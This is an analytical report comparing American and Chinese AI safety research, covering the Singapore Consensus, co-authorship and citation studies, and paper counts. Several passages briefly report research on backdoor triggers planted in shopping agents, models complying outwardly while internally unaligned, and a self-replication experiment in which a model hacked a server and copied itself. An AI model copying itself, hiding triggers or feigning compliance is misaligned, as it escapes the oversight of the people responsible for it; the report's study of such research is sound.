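The 2026 text began as a synthesis of research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other recent lists of priorities. The organisers sent it to a 14-member steering committee and to all participants, then revised it several times after written comments and in-person discussion. They designed the final version to bring together points of broad consensus. The 2025 edition followed much the same process, with an eight-member committee.

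Participants in such a process mostly react to a draft, so it matters where the draft came from. Tegmark and colleagues name 13 sources of priorities besides the Safety Report. Five are organisations: the UK's safety institute, the American standards agency NIST, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. None of the five is Chinese. If a Chinese scientist accepts a list that began this way, this shows that the list is acceptable in China, but not that Chinese scientists would have written the same one. A stronger test would be to have each national group write its own list before seeing anyone else's.

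The organisers also chose whom to invite, and they had a result in mind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus", according to its official page. Researchers who consider loss of control a distraction have less reason to attend such a meeting, and organisers have less reason to invite them. The 2025 list of contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft but nobody from a Chinese AI company. The 2026 list included people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI, so the second edition is better evidence about Chinese industry than the first, though contributors again spoke as individuals.

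Disputed points can disappear during revision. Casper and Mindermann report "productive points of discussion on some points of disagreement" but give no vote counts or dissenting opinions, so readers can't tell what the drafters removed. Political content is a likely candidate for removal because it tops the list of risks in China's chatbot standards but is not one of the 2026 edition's seven policy areas for its priorities. Those areas are cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health, AI agents, open-weight models, and loss of control.

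The drafters seem to have sometimes kept a contested topic and recorded the doubt next to it. The text includes scalable oversight, in which weaker systems or people supervise stronger ones, but adds that the same methods could help developers build systems that nobody can reliably monitor. It also includes research on the inner workings of models but notes that the practical value of this work is unclear.

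The list also lacks weights, so nobody can use it to calculate an agenda distance. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that contributors disagree about how to prioritise the research objectives. Suppose 70% of one country's safety papers are on risk assessment and 10% are on each of the other three pillars, while 70% of another's are on societal resilience and 10% are on each of the other three. Researchers in both countries could sincerely endorse all four pillars, but the distance between their agendas would be 0.60. The organisers could have learned more by asking each participant to divide 100 points among the topics in private, before the discussion and again the following year.

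### How many of the same people signed

The joint texts are not fully independent evidence of convergence, because many of the same people worked on them. All eight members of the 2025 Singapore committee returned to the steering committee in 2026. Four of the six new members had contributed to the first edition, and only Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory had not. The conveners of the International Dialogues, Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, all sit on the committee. Bengio also chairs the Safety Report from which the Singapore drafters drew their material, and Sören Mindermann, a lead writer of the 2026 Consensus, worked on that report too.

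These overlaps create the same difficulty for texts that Galton's problem describes for countries. A small group of scientists shaped all three texts, and each later text borrowed from earlier ones, so their agreement does not amount to three independent observations.

The wider group of contributors changed much more. Of the 94 people on the 2026 list outside the committee and the writing team, 19 had been on the 2025 lists. This mostly new group accepted a similar set of topics, which is a check on the first edition, but only a modest one because they were commenting on an update of the earlier text.

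Two of the committee's eight members in 2025 worked at Chinese institutions, compared with five of the 14 in 2026. Of the other nine members in 2026, four worked at American organisations, three in Singapore and two in Canada. The committee had no member from Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea or India, although people from all of them contributed. Agreement within the committee is therefore mainly agreement among scientists in four countries.

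### Why the agreement still counts for something

A defender of these texts can reply that agreement among leading scientists is informative whatever the procedure. The committee members know the field well, have reputations to protect and could have declined to take part. Some also had reasons to object to the text's contents. For example, Casper and Mindermann propose that authorities outside a company should be able to learn more about how it uses its most capable models internally. People from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the document containing that proposal. A contributor need not endorse every sentence, but a proposal that most of them found absurd would probably not have remained after several rounds of comments.

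Detail matters here too, because almost anyone can agree that AI should be safe, but it is harder to get a mixed group to accept that researchers should define red lines for loss of control, or should retrain open models to be harmful in order to test them. The drafters kept the section on loss of control specific, which they could not have done if scientists in China and the United States had disagreed about whether the problem was real.

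Such texts may also cause convergence, even if they are not good evidence that it has already happened. Committee members direct laboratories, supervise students and advise governments. If Zhou Bowen funds projects from the list in Shanghai, agendas could grow closer in the following years.

The reply is convincing about which problems senior scientists recognise. The Singapore texts are fairly strong evidence that a group of these scientists in China, North America and Singapore recognises the same list of problems. They are weak evidence of how much work each country puts into each problem. They provide almost no evidence of change over time, because nobody measured the level of agreement in either year.

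### Areas of mutual interest

Rivals that agree on a problem may still be unable to work on it together. The Singapore Consensus uses the phrase "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that developers can share with little risk to themselves. In the 2026 edition, Casper and Mindermann include among these areas carefully defined risk thresholds, shared systems for reporting incidents, common standards for AI agents, and hardware-enabled mechanisms. These mechanisms are features built into chips that would let a country prove who is running what, where and on how much computing power, without revealing the model.

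The drafters rely on Bucknall and colleagues, who identified four risks of rivals cooperating on safety research. The work may make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It may help a rival catch up. It may reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a power grid. It may also give a rival the chance to do harm directly, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of research against these risks and judged verification and shared protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

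**Verification** means checking a claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Because it only checks existing claims, the research need not make AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members may fly over one another's territory but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its security. A rival that helped design the method could also build in a way to fake compliance, though developing the method in public and paying people to find its flaws would reduce that danger.

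**Protocols** are written procedures and good practices. Countries reveal little when they write down what they both already know. The risk is more political, since governments and companies have used international standards bodies to favour their own interests.

**Infrastructure** includes the computers and software that safety researchers use. People could also use a shared computing cluster to train a dangerous model. Sharing testing software such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot probably reveals little sensitive information.

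**Evaluations** carry less obvious risks. Testers need techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and these techniques can also improve the model. For instance, telling language models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems. A test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress. A serious test of cyberattack skills may require secret knowledge of a country's defences. Rivals could begin with tests for false or biased content, or with general research on what makes a test reliable.

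The Singapore drafters are more optimistic about this last area than Bucknall and colleagues, whose analysis they cite. Casper and Mindermann list "risk evaluations" among the promising areas for cooperation and call better tests of dangerous capabilities a shared global interest. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations one of the harder areas, though not one to avoid. The two positions are compatible if countries can want the same result without being willing to produce it together. The US and Chinese governments may both want a good test of whether a model helps terrorists make a pathogen, but refuse to build it jointly. They would then work on the same problem separately and publish nothing together.

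The ratings are reasoned judgments, not measurements, and they come from one side of the rivalry. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution. Five of them also worked on the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Chinese analysts might rank the areas differently. For example, they could see verification through chips as riskier, because the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips and would have influence over how they work.

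### The Trump–Xi summit of September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House in late September 2026 and took up the dialogue they had agreed on in May. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the meeting launched the dialogue but left competition over technology unresolved. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the first session by November.

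The two governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported along with a plan to speed up work on military crisis communications. The early account of the channel came from Washington. Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House statements, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

Neither Trump nor Xi agreed to slow AI development at their summit. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control. Xi's wording resembles that of the scientists' statements, but he did not commit to research or to limits on development.

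An incident channel is consistent with the view of Bucknall and colleagues, who place incident reporting among the protocols that rivals can share at relatively low risk. They add that countries need a common definition of an "AI incident" and rules about what to report and to whom. Without these, one government might report a chatbot that encouraged a suicide while the other reported only incidents at least as serious as an attack on a power grid.

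The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That wording may leave the channel's scope unclear. In the Singapore Consensus, superintelligence means AI that can do any cognitive work far better than people, whereas the past year's incidents involved much more limited systems. Officials will have to decide which of these the channel covers, and they could do so even if their countries' researchers were working on entirely different problems.

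## Who writes together and who cites whom

Unlike joint texts, which record what scientists and officials were willing to sign, papers record what researchers did with one another's work. A paper with authors in two countries shows that they worked on the same problem together, and a citation shows at least that an author knew of someone else's result. Co-authorship and citations don't measure agendas directly, but there are large numbers of dated records of both. Most studies of these records cover AI research as a whole, and the few on safety do not compare countries.

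### Joint papers across all of AI

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Science and Public Policy*) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and divided the period into four phases. Until 2009, the collaboration network had a single Western centre. China became a second centre between 2010 and 2016. Collaboration peaked from 2017 to 2021 despite political strain, and from 2022 the network entered a "strategic bifurcation". Zhang and colleagues think government intervention and industrial strategy increasingly shape who works with whom.

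Gallo and colleagues date the separation much earlier, to the 2000s. Using randomised networks built from about 2 million AI papers, they find that the United States and China have been moving apart since then in both citations and joint papers. The two countries were therefore falling further below the expected level of integration during the years that Zhang and colleagues call a peak. Both findings can be right, because counts can rise while integration falls relative to what is expected.

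Raw counts of joint papers suggest that the United States and China collaborate closely on AI research. Daniel Hook, chief executive of the research technology company Digital Science, analyzed papers from 2000 to 2024 and found that China was the strongest AI collaborator of the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU (Ellis, 2025, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*). Gallo and colleagues found that the United States and China have written more AI papers together since 2008 than any other pair of countries. The number of joint papers kept rising, but the expected number rose faster as China's research community grew.

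WIRED examined more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and found that about 3% involved both American and Chinese institutions, according to *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (The Deep View, 2026). Whether 3% is low depends on how many papers each country had. Chinese institutions produced 17.5% of NeurIPS papers in 2021, according to *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022). If that share had stayed the same and half of all papers had an American author, random pairing would have made almost 9% of papers joint. China's share has probably risen since 2021, which would widen the gap between the expected and observed shares.

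AI researchers do not generally avoid foreign partners. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), a Chinese news article on an index of frontier AI research, reports that about 60% of papers involve collaboration between institutions and 29.9% involve international collaboration. The samples differ, but the gap between 3% and 29.9% suggests that most international AI collaborations do not link the two largest producers.

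The separation extends beyond AI. In *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 39 million papers in all sciences from 2000 to 2022. After adjusting for each city's output and the distance between cities, they found almost no tendency for American and Chinese researchers to work together, and this slight tendency declined after 2015. In raw counts, collaboration may have declined less in AI than in other fields. ETO, which publishes data on emerging technology, noted that joint US–China papers across all fields fell by 5% in 2021 but that those in AI did not.

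Gallo and colleagues found that other countries' research ties with the United States and China shifted in different directions between 2000 and 2021. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. India, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Poland moved closer to China and away from the United States, although Indian and American researchers still worked together more than expected. Within the EU, the countries producing the most research moved closer to smaller neighbours but away from one another, so treating European research as a single community is risky.

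The data behind these trends end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and before any government had founded an AI safety institute. Today's safety researchers joined the network these trends describe, but they may behave differently.

### The people who carry the links

A small group of researchers who have moved between China and the US account for much of the contact between the two countries. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) covers 5.4 million AI papers and about 363,000 AI scientists from 2000 to 2021. It matches scientists who had published in one country and then moved to the other with colleagues of similar career length, productivity and citation record who did not make that move.

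Scientists in China who had come from the United States wrote 54% of their later papers with US-based co-authors, compared with under 3% for the matched group. Scientists in the United States who had come from China wrote 42% of theirs with China-based co-authors, compared with 1.5% for their matched group. The study does not count students who moved before publishing anything as movers, so it leaves out one of the most common routes between the countries.

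AlShebli and colleagues also found that joint papers had more impact, measured by citations in the first two years, than papers that either country produced without the other. Min and colleagues likewise report that joint papers are cited more. This may be because the two countries have complementary strengths. But stronger scientists may also find it easier to attract foreign partners, and matching can only correct for differences that a database records. And if researchers everywhere favour domestic work, a joint paper will get extra citations because it counts as domestic in both countries, even if it is no better than other papers.

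More Chinese researchers are now staying in China. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, tracks where top AI researchers come from and where they work. Between 2022 and 2025, the share working in China rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, while the share working in the United States fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* (2026). If fewer Chinese researchers spend part of their careers in the United States, fewer will later have American colleagues to write with, though the effect could take years to show up in joint papers.

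### Networks within AI safety

There is much less evidence on safety research. A team of social science PhD students mapped co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors were in one connected network. Fewer than 10% had several affiliations across their papers, but they made up over 60% of the authors who most often linked others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central in the network than the leading universities, which suggests that their staff mostly write with one another.

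The students compared universities, companies and non-profits, but not countries. Their sample could not have supported a comparison by country. They chose the papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, and checked their choice against reading lists from places such as Berkeley and Harvard, so Chinese work that American specialists do not read was unlikely to be included. Even for Western research the sample is small, and adding papers from the field's fellowship programmes might double it.

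Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. Safety here includes loss of control and robustness, while ethics covers fairness, accountability and present harms to people. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and just 609 matched both.

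Among authors who wrote at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the two fields are structurally separate and depend on a few people to connect them.

Roytburg and Miller tested the separation between the fields by shuffling the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors. The comparison supports the separation but makes it look less dramatic. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, against 21.5% with shuffled labels. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, against 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this reliance on a few people comes from the general shape of the network. By the keyword count, 51% of the repeat authors had worked on both subjects.

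Roytburg and Miller do not break their results down by country either. They looked for a divide between safety and ethics and found one, but their results don't show whether it is deeper than the divide between the United States and China. To compare the two, a researcher would have to sort the same authors by field and by country, then calculate observed-to-expected ratios for four groups: American safety, American ethics, Chinese safety and Chinese ethics.

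If the divide between fields turned out to be deeper than the one between countries, national averages would be a poor guide to agreement. An American who studies deceptive models might share more problems with a safety researcher in Shanghai than with a fairness researcher in the same building. Suppose 60% of one country's papers are on safety and 40% on ethics, while another's split is 90% to 10%. Even if researchers in each field study exactly the same problems in both countries, the agenda distance is 0.30, entirely because of the difference in the fields' relative size.

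Part of the apparent gap between safety and ethics research may be a gap between countries that do a lot of fairness research and countries that do little. In *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on AI bias, American institutions contributed to 389 papers, British ones to 79, and Chinese and German ones to 60 each. Chinese authors made up only 1.5% of contributors to work on general fairness, and most collaboration was among a few Western countries. Zhao and colleagues noticed the same imbalance at FAccT, a fairness conference that is one of Roytburg and Miller's 12 venues.

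### Who cites whom

Researchers who never write together may still read each other's work. To test this, Zhao and colleagues collected NeurIPS papers from 2012 to 2021 and sorted them by their authors' region. They removed papers with authors in more than one region, and papers from large multinational companies because their author records rarely give a local office. This left 1,792 of the 9,460 papers.

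American papers made up 60% of this set but received 34% of the citations in Chinese papers. Chinese papers made up 34% of the set but received only 9% of the citations in American papers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the two communities work in parallel, with little influence on each other.

The set of citing papers is an awkward baseline, however, because many references go to older papers, from years when China published less, or to work from outside the three regions. Even home citation looks low against it, since American papers gave 41% of their citations to American work and Chinese papers gave 21% to Chinese work. It is safer to compare how the two communities cited the same literature. Chinese papers gave 34% of their citations to American work, modestly below the 41% that American papers gave. American papers gave 9% to Chinese work, less than half the 21% that Chinese papers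 gave. Chinese authors cited American papers more often than Chinese ones, so the neglect was mainly of Chinese work by American authors.

Wu and colleagues found the same asymmetry across the sciences. American papers showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese work, while Chinese papers showed a much stronger tendency to cite American work. Differences in quality could explain some of this, but probably not all. In chemistry, *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) controlled for research quality and still found that US researchers cited Chinese scientists 28% less than scientists from other countries. The gap was smaller only for Chinese chemists with unusually deep American networks.

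Whether Chinese researchers unduly favour Chinese work is more disputed. *Paper tiger? Chinese science and home bias in citations* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) measured home bias using 3.75 million articles published in 461 top English-language journals between 2000 and 2021. It defined home bias as the share of a country's citations that come from that country, minus the country's share of the world's publications. China received 57.2% of its citations from China, giving it a home bias of 42.3 percentage points, compared with 15.9 for the United States. China had the largest bias in 18 of 20 fields, and its bias had grown from 28.5 points at the start of the period.

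Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, analyzed about 45 million publications and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They shuffled citations among papers while preserving each paper's number of references, its number of citations and the publication years. They then divided the real rate at which each country's papers cited its own research by the shuffled rate. China's ratio stayed above 1, as every country's did, but it had fallen for about 15 years and was no higher than that of other major producers.

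Some of the disagreement comes from how home bias is calculated. Suppose a country's own researchers are always ten times as likely as foreigners to cite any of its papers. When the country produces 2% of the world's papers, it will get about 17% of its citations from home, which is 15 points more than its share of papers, or 8.5 times that share. When it produces 20%, it will get 71% from home, which is 51 points more but only 3.6 times its share. Home bias therefore appears to grow if measured by the difference and shrink if measured by the ratio, even though researchers' preferences haven't changed. China's share of articles in the top journals rose from 1.1% to 25.8% over the period that *Paper tiger?* covers, so neither trend is good evidence that Chinese researchers became more or less inward-looking.

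The disagreement about levels is harder to settle. *Paper tiger?* reports that, on average, Chinese researchers were about 7.6 times as likely as foreigners to cite a Chinese paper, while the ratio for Americans citing American papers was about 2.2. The number of papers each country publishes does not by itself produce that difference. But Chinese papers are newer on average, and a recent article can be cited only by other recent papers, which are more often Chinese. Deng and colleagues allow for this by holding publication years fixed. They also caution that when a country leads a field, researchers there who cite domestic papers may just be citing the best work.

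No published study appears to measure who cites whom across borders within AI safety. The general results are a weak substitute because *Paper tiger?* covers journals, whereas AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Safety is also a small field where a few well-known papers may attract attention everywhere. Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship because citations are noisy and run in one direction, but that direction would be the most useful part for comparing countries.

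### Influence without a shared agenda

If Chinese safety papers cite American ones and get few citations back, the most likely explanation is that American work influences Chinese researchers more than the reverse. This would not show that the two groups want to solve the same problems, because people cite a paper when they use its method, test their system on its data, disagree with it or want to please a reviewer. A Chinese team could take an American technique for breaking a chatbot's safeguards and use it to check whether the chatbot produces politically forbidden text. Citing the American paper would make the two groups' research look closely related, although few American safety researchers share that goal.

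Zhao and colleagues give an example from computer vision. Duke University withdrew a video dataset for tracking people across cameras because the students in it had not consented. Researchers in China kept using the data, so their papers drew on American work while disregarding the American judgment that nobody should use it.

Missing citations are just as ambiguous. Two groups may work on the same problem without knowing of each other, or may know of each other's work and not cite it. Deep Forests, a machine learning method from Nanjing University, had more than 600 citations by 2022, mostly from Chinese authors. American researchers may have found it unhelpful or never come across it.

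A better sign of a shared agenda would be that researchers in different countries often cited each other's work on the same narrow problem. Another would be overlap in reference lists, because papers that cite the same earlier works usually deal with related questions even if they don't cite each other. Neither sign would replace a direct comparison of topics.

Researchers also influence one another through models and software. The Deep View reports that Meta's Llama models were a key element in more than 100 of the NeurIPS papers from Chinese institutions, and that Alibaba's Qwen models played a part in more than 60 papers by American authors. In safety research, such reuse could matter more than citation, because groups that study the same models tend to find the same faults.

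### What the records leave out

All these studies sort people by institution, as this comparison does, so the results reveal little about nationality or personal ties. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, note that researchers from China have long been among the largest contributors to advanced AI research at American companies and universities. A paper by two former Tsinghua classmates counts as international if one works at Stanford and the other in China, but as purely American if both work at Stanford. Zhao and colleagues point out that some laboratories in the United States consist largely of Chinese students. If those students cite Chinese work more than their American colleagues do, the figures understate the separation between the two research cultures.

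The studies also assign papers to countries by different rules, so it is unsafe to set their percentages side by side.

| Study | Papers | Years | Rule for assigning a country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallo and colleagues | AI papers in the OpenAlex database | 1990–2021 | Every country among the authors' institutions |
| AlShebli and colleagues | AI papers in Microsoft Academic Graph | 2000–2021 | Last author's institution |
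| Zhao and colleagues | NeurIPS papers | 2012–2021 | Authors' region; mixed papers left out |
| *Paper tiger?* | Top journals in 20 fields | 2000–2021 | Divided among all listed addresses |
| Deng and colleagues | Web of Science, all fields | 1980–2025 | First author's institution |
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety and ethics papers at 12 conferences | 2020–2025 | None |

Missing records can distort the results too. Zhao and colleagues had to discard 43% of their papers because AMiner, a database run by a Chinese company, had no information on the authors. They suspect this left too many Chinese papers in the sample.

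Much company research never becomes a paper. A developer may test an unreleased model, change its training as a result and publish nothing, or put a summary on its own website where no citation index will find it. Caixin reports that universities and public institutes are still at the core of Chinese AI research, with influence concentrated in a few leading firms and new laboratories, while companies are more widely involved in American research. A database of academic papers may therefore miss more of the American safety agenda than of the Chinese one. It can also miss cooperation between governments, since two safety institutes can test a model together without writing an academic article.

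Language coverage creates a bias in the opposite direction. Large international databases cover English far better than Chinese, so they miss Chinese work written for a domestic audience. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay expect that adding journals in other languages would increase the measured home bias of countries like China, whose scientists often publish in domestic journals. Adding Chinese-language journals would probably also lower the ratio of joint papers, because they carry few articles with American co-authors.

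Leaving out preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, is a particular problem when measuring safety research. Safety researchers often respond to a new model within weeks, and a conference paper on the same work may appear a year later or never. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they are unreviewed and to avoid counting papers twice, but they acknowledge that this may hide the newest research. They also had to omit the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, another large conference, because these were not yet in the archives. If Chinese and American researchers had begun reading each other more closely in 2026, hardly any of these studies could have detected it.

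## What each country's safety papers are about

The topics of safety papers are more direct evidence about agendas than citations are. Researchers have counted safety papers by country with some care, but few have sorted them by topic, and those few use different definitions of safety.

### How much each country publishes

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has made the largest counts of AI safety articles. Its staff wrote a broad definition of AI safety, trained a machine learning model to recognise articles that fit it, and ran the model over a database of hundreds of millions of academic articles. The model sometimes picks out articles that don't fit, so ETO presents the results as estimates. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covers 2017 to 2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* covers 2018 to 2023.

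| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | About 30,000 | About 45,000 |
| Safety as a share of AI research | 2% | 2% |
| Articles with American authors | 40% | 30% |
| Articles with Chinese authors | 12% | 12% |
| Articles with European authors | 19% | 18% |
| Top-cited articles with American authors | 58% | 44% |
| Top-cited articles with Chinese authors | 20% | 18% |
| Top-cited articles with European authors | 15% | 17% |

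China ranks second among individual countries, followed in the later period by the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada. An article with authors in two countries counts for both. Of the ten institutions that published the most, only Tsinghua University, in fifth place, was outside the United States. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign author.

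ETO found that Chinese authors, compared with American ones, were less prevalent in safety research than in AI overall or in its other subfields. In every subfield, the database leaves out articles that have no English title or abstract, which lowers China's share. This omission can explain the difference only if Chinese researchers are more likely to use Chinese when they write about safety.

The safety articles China does produce are well cited. ETO defines top-cited articles as the most-cited tenth from each year. In the later period, China's share of these was 1.5 times its share of all safety articles, and the American ratio was almost the same. Joint articles may partly explain both ratios, because they tend to attract more citations and count for both countries.

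The sharp drop in the American share is probably not a real trend. A change in the database or the model is a more likely explanation. The share fell from 40% of about 30,000 articles in the earlier period to 30% of about 45,000 in the later one. American authors would therefore have contributed to only about 1,500 of the 15,000 additional articles, even though the two periods share five of their six years. ETO describes the American decline among top-cited articles as a couple of percentage points relative to Europe, and perhaps not meaningful, but its published figures show a fall of 14 points.

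### Concordia AI's count of Chinese papers

Concordia AI applies a much stricter rule. Its database includes preprints and published papers only if Chinese authors contributed substantially to them and they study large models or AI models for scientific research, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI wanted a clearly defined dataset and accepted that the rule would exclude many relevant papers on smaller models.

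Under this rule, Chinese researchers released about 6 papers a month from April 2023 and nearly 15 a month in the six months before the report appeared in May 2024. Concordia AI's 2026 edition put the monthly number at around 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). It also found that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

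These figures are consistent with the total in Concordia AI's newsletter issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), which put the database at over 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025. The monthly averages in the 2024 report imply about 130 papers in the first 13 months, leaving about 570 for the next 19 months. That is 30 a month, which fits a rise from 15 to more than 36 a month. In *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about a visit in July 2026, host Nathan Labenz also gives 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026, but he took that number from the same database, so it is not an independent check.

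The number of key research groups rose from 11 in 2024 to 28 in 2026, and 20 of the 28 were at universities. In 2024 a group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors on at least three papers in the dataset. Those authors usually guide the work. If Concordia AI kept the three-paper threshold, more groups would pass it just because groups were publishing more.

No comparable count exists for the United States. Labenz asked AI models to estimate the number for the English-speaking countries and got answers from 50 to a few hundred papers a month. That range is too wide to show whether China has caught up.

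### What the Chinese papers study

Alignment was the most common research direction in the 2024 data. Chinese groups studied how to make a trained model forget material, how to align several AI agents that work together, and whether a model's values stay consistent across languages. Work on robustness was also strong. For example, researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI changed the behavior of shopping agents by planting hidden triggers in them. Other papers dealt with misuse in chemistry, watermarks for AI-generated text and the detection of deepfakes. Evaluations had begun to cover power-seeking and biological misuse in addition to toxicity, bias and forbidden content.

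Interpretability made up a much smaller share of papers than the other directions, partly because much Chinese interpretability work used models too small to meet Concordia AI's inclusion rule. The same rule would also exclude some American papers. The 2024 data therefore show that China published little on the inner workings of large models, but not that it neglected interpretability compared with other countries.

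The topics have since broadened. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted papers on superalignment, the problem of aligning AI more capable than people. *AI Safety in China #23* reported work on safe protein models and on measuring the risk that agents will copy themselves.

Concordia AI described a "flood" of papers on agent security by spring 2026. An autonomous agent called OpenClaw had become a craze in China earlier that year, and the cybersecurity authorities had issued warnings about it. According to AI Safety in China, Tsinghua and Ant Group responded with a security framework covering an agent's whole life cycle, the Beijing AI Safety Institute built an auditing tool, and a team from a state research academy and two universities disclosed a vulnerability along with a patch. These groups seem to have been responding to the same new product rather than following foreign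 research.

Interpretability research has also grown. One paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory is motivated by the concern that a model may comply outwardly while its internal representations remain unaligned. Another, *SafeSeek*, looks for the parts of a model responsible for safe behaviour, and a group led from Peking University tried to find and reactivate safety mechanisms that later training had suppressed.

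More papers on a topic do not necessarily mean that it has a larger share of the total. China's total output of safety papers almost quadrupled between early 2024 and April 2026, so the number of interpretability papers could have grown just as much without their share increasing. Five of the 12 papers that Concordia AI listed in its spring 2026 newsletter are about agents, but that proportion can't be used to estimate the topic's share of all papers because the editors chose the 12 as examples, not as a random sample.

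### Why nobody can yet compute an agenda distance

Measuring the distance between two countries' agendas requires sorting their papers into the same categories. Concordia AI has sorted only Chinese papers, and there appears to be no published breakdown of American or British safety papers that uses its categories. ETO covers every country but has published only examples of prominent topics in the field as a whole, such as data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias.

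The closest comparisons between countries cover AI research in general. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) compared the ten most common topics in research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in the United States, China and the United Kingdom. Researchers in all three countries gave substantial attention to adapting models efficiently, improving their reasoning and reducing hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). Each country also had its own specialities. Of the shared topics, only hallucination is close to a safety topic, so the overlap is weak evidence about safety research.

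*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divides AI research into 150 topics and measures the comparative advantage of the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany and France in each. A country has a comparative advantage in a topic when that topic makes up a larger share of its papers than of the world's papers. The same method would work for safety research if someone first divided safety into topics.

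Older studies also found evidence that AI topics in general were converging. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2020), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, analysed 60 years of abstracts and found that China's choice of topics tended to lag behind America's between 2000 and 2010, after which the two became more similar. Min and colleagues found a similar lag that later disappeared. If safety agendas turn out to be alike, some of the similarity may be due to this broader convergence in AI research.

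Comparing even one topic would be useful. Topic shares add up to 1, so agenda distance cannot be smaller than the gap on any single topic. If, for example, interpretability made up 5% of Chinese safety papers and 20% of American ones, the distance would be at least 0.15, whatever the other papers were about. A researcher could find this minimum by applying one definition of interpretability to both countries' papers, and could repeat the count for earlier years to see whether the gap had narrowed.

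### Similar papers from China and the West

In The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz compared individual papers because there were no shared categories for counting them. He described many Chinese papers as near counterparts of Western work and suggested that almost every one has an American equivalent.

One of these pairs concerns self-replication, the ability of an AI system to make a working copy of itself. *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, a Chinese paper from December 2024, reported that existing models could do this. Labenz compared it with an experiment by the American group Palisade Research, which reached the same conclusion. In Palisade's experiment, a Chinese open-weight model hacked into another server, copied itself there and set up the copy, so the experiment tested hacking skill as well as copying.

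This pair looks more like parallel work than borrowing. The podcast discussed Palisade's experiment in 2026, more than a year after the Chinese paper appeared, although Palisade had worked on related questions for some time. The Chinese paper's title may instead come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which had proposed a red line on self-copying nine months before the paper came out. The timing is only suggestive, but it illustrates how a joint statement could shape research.

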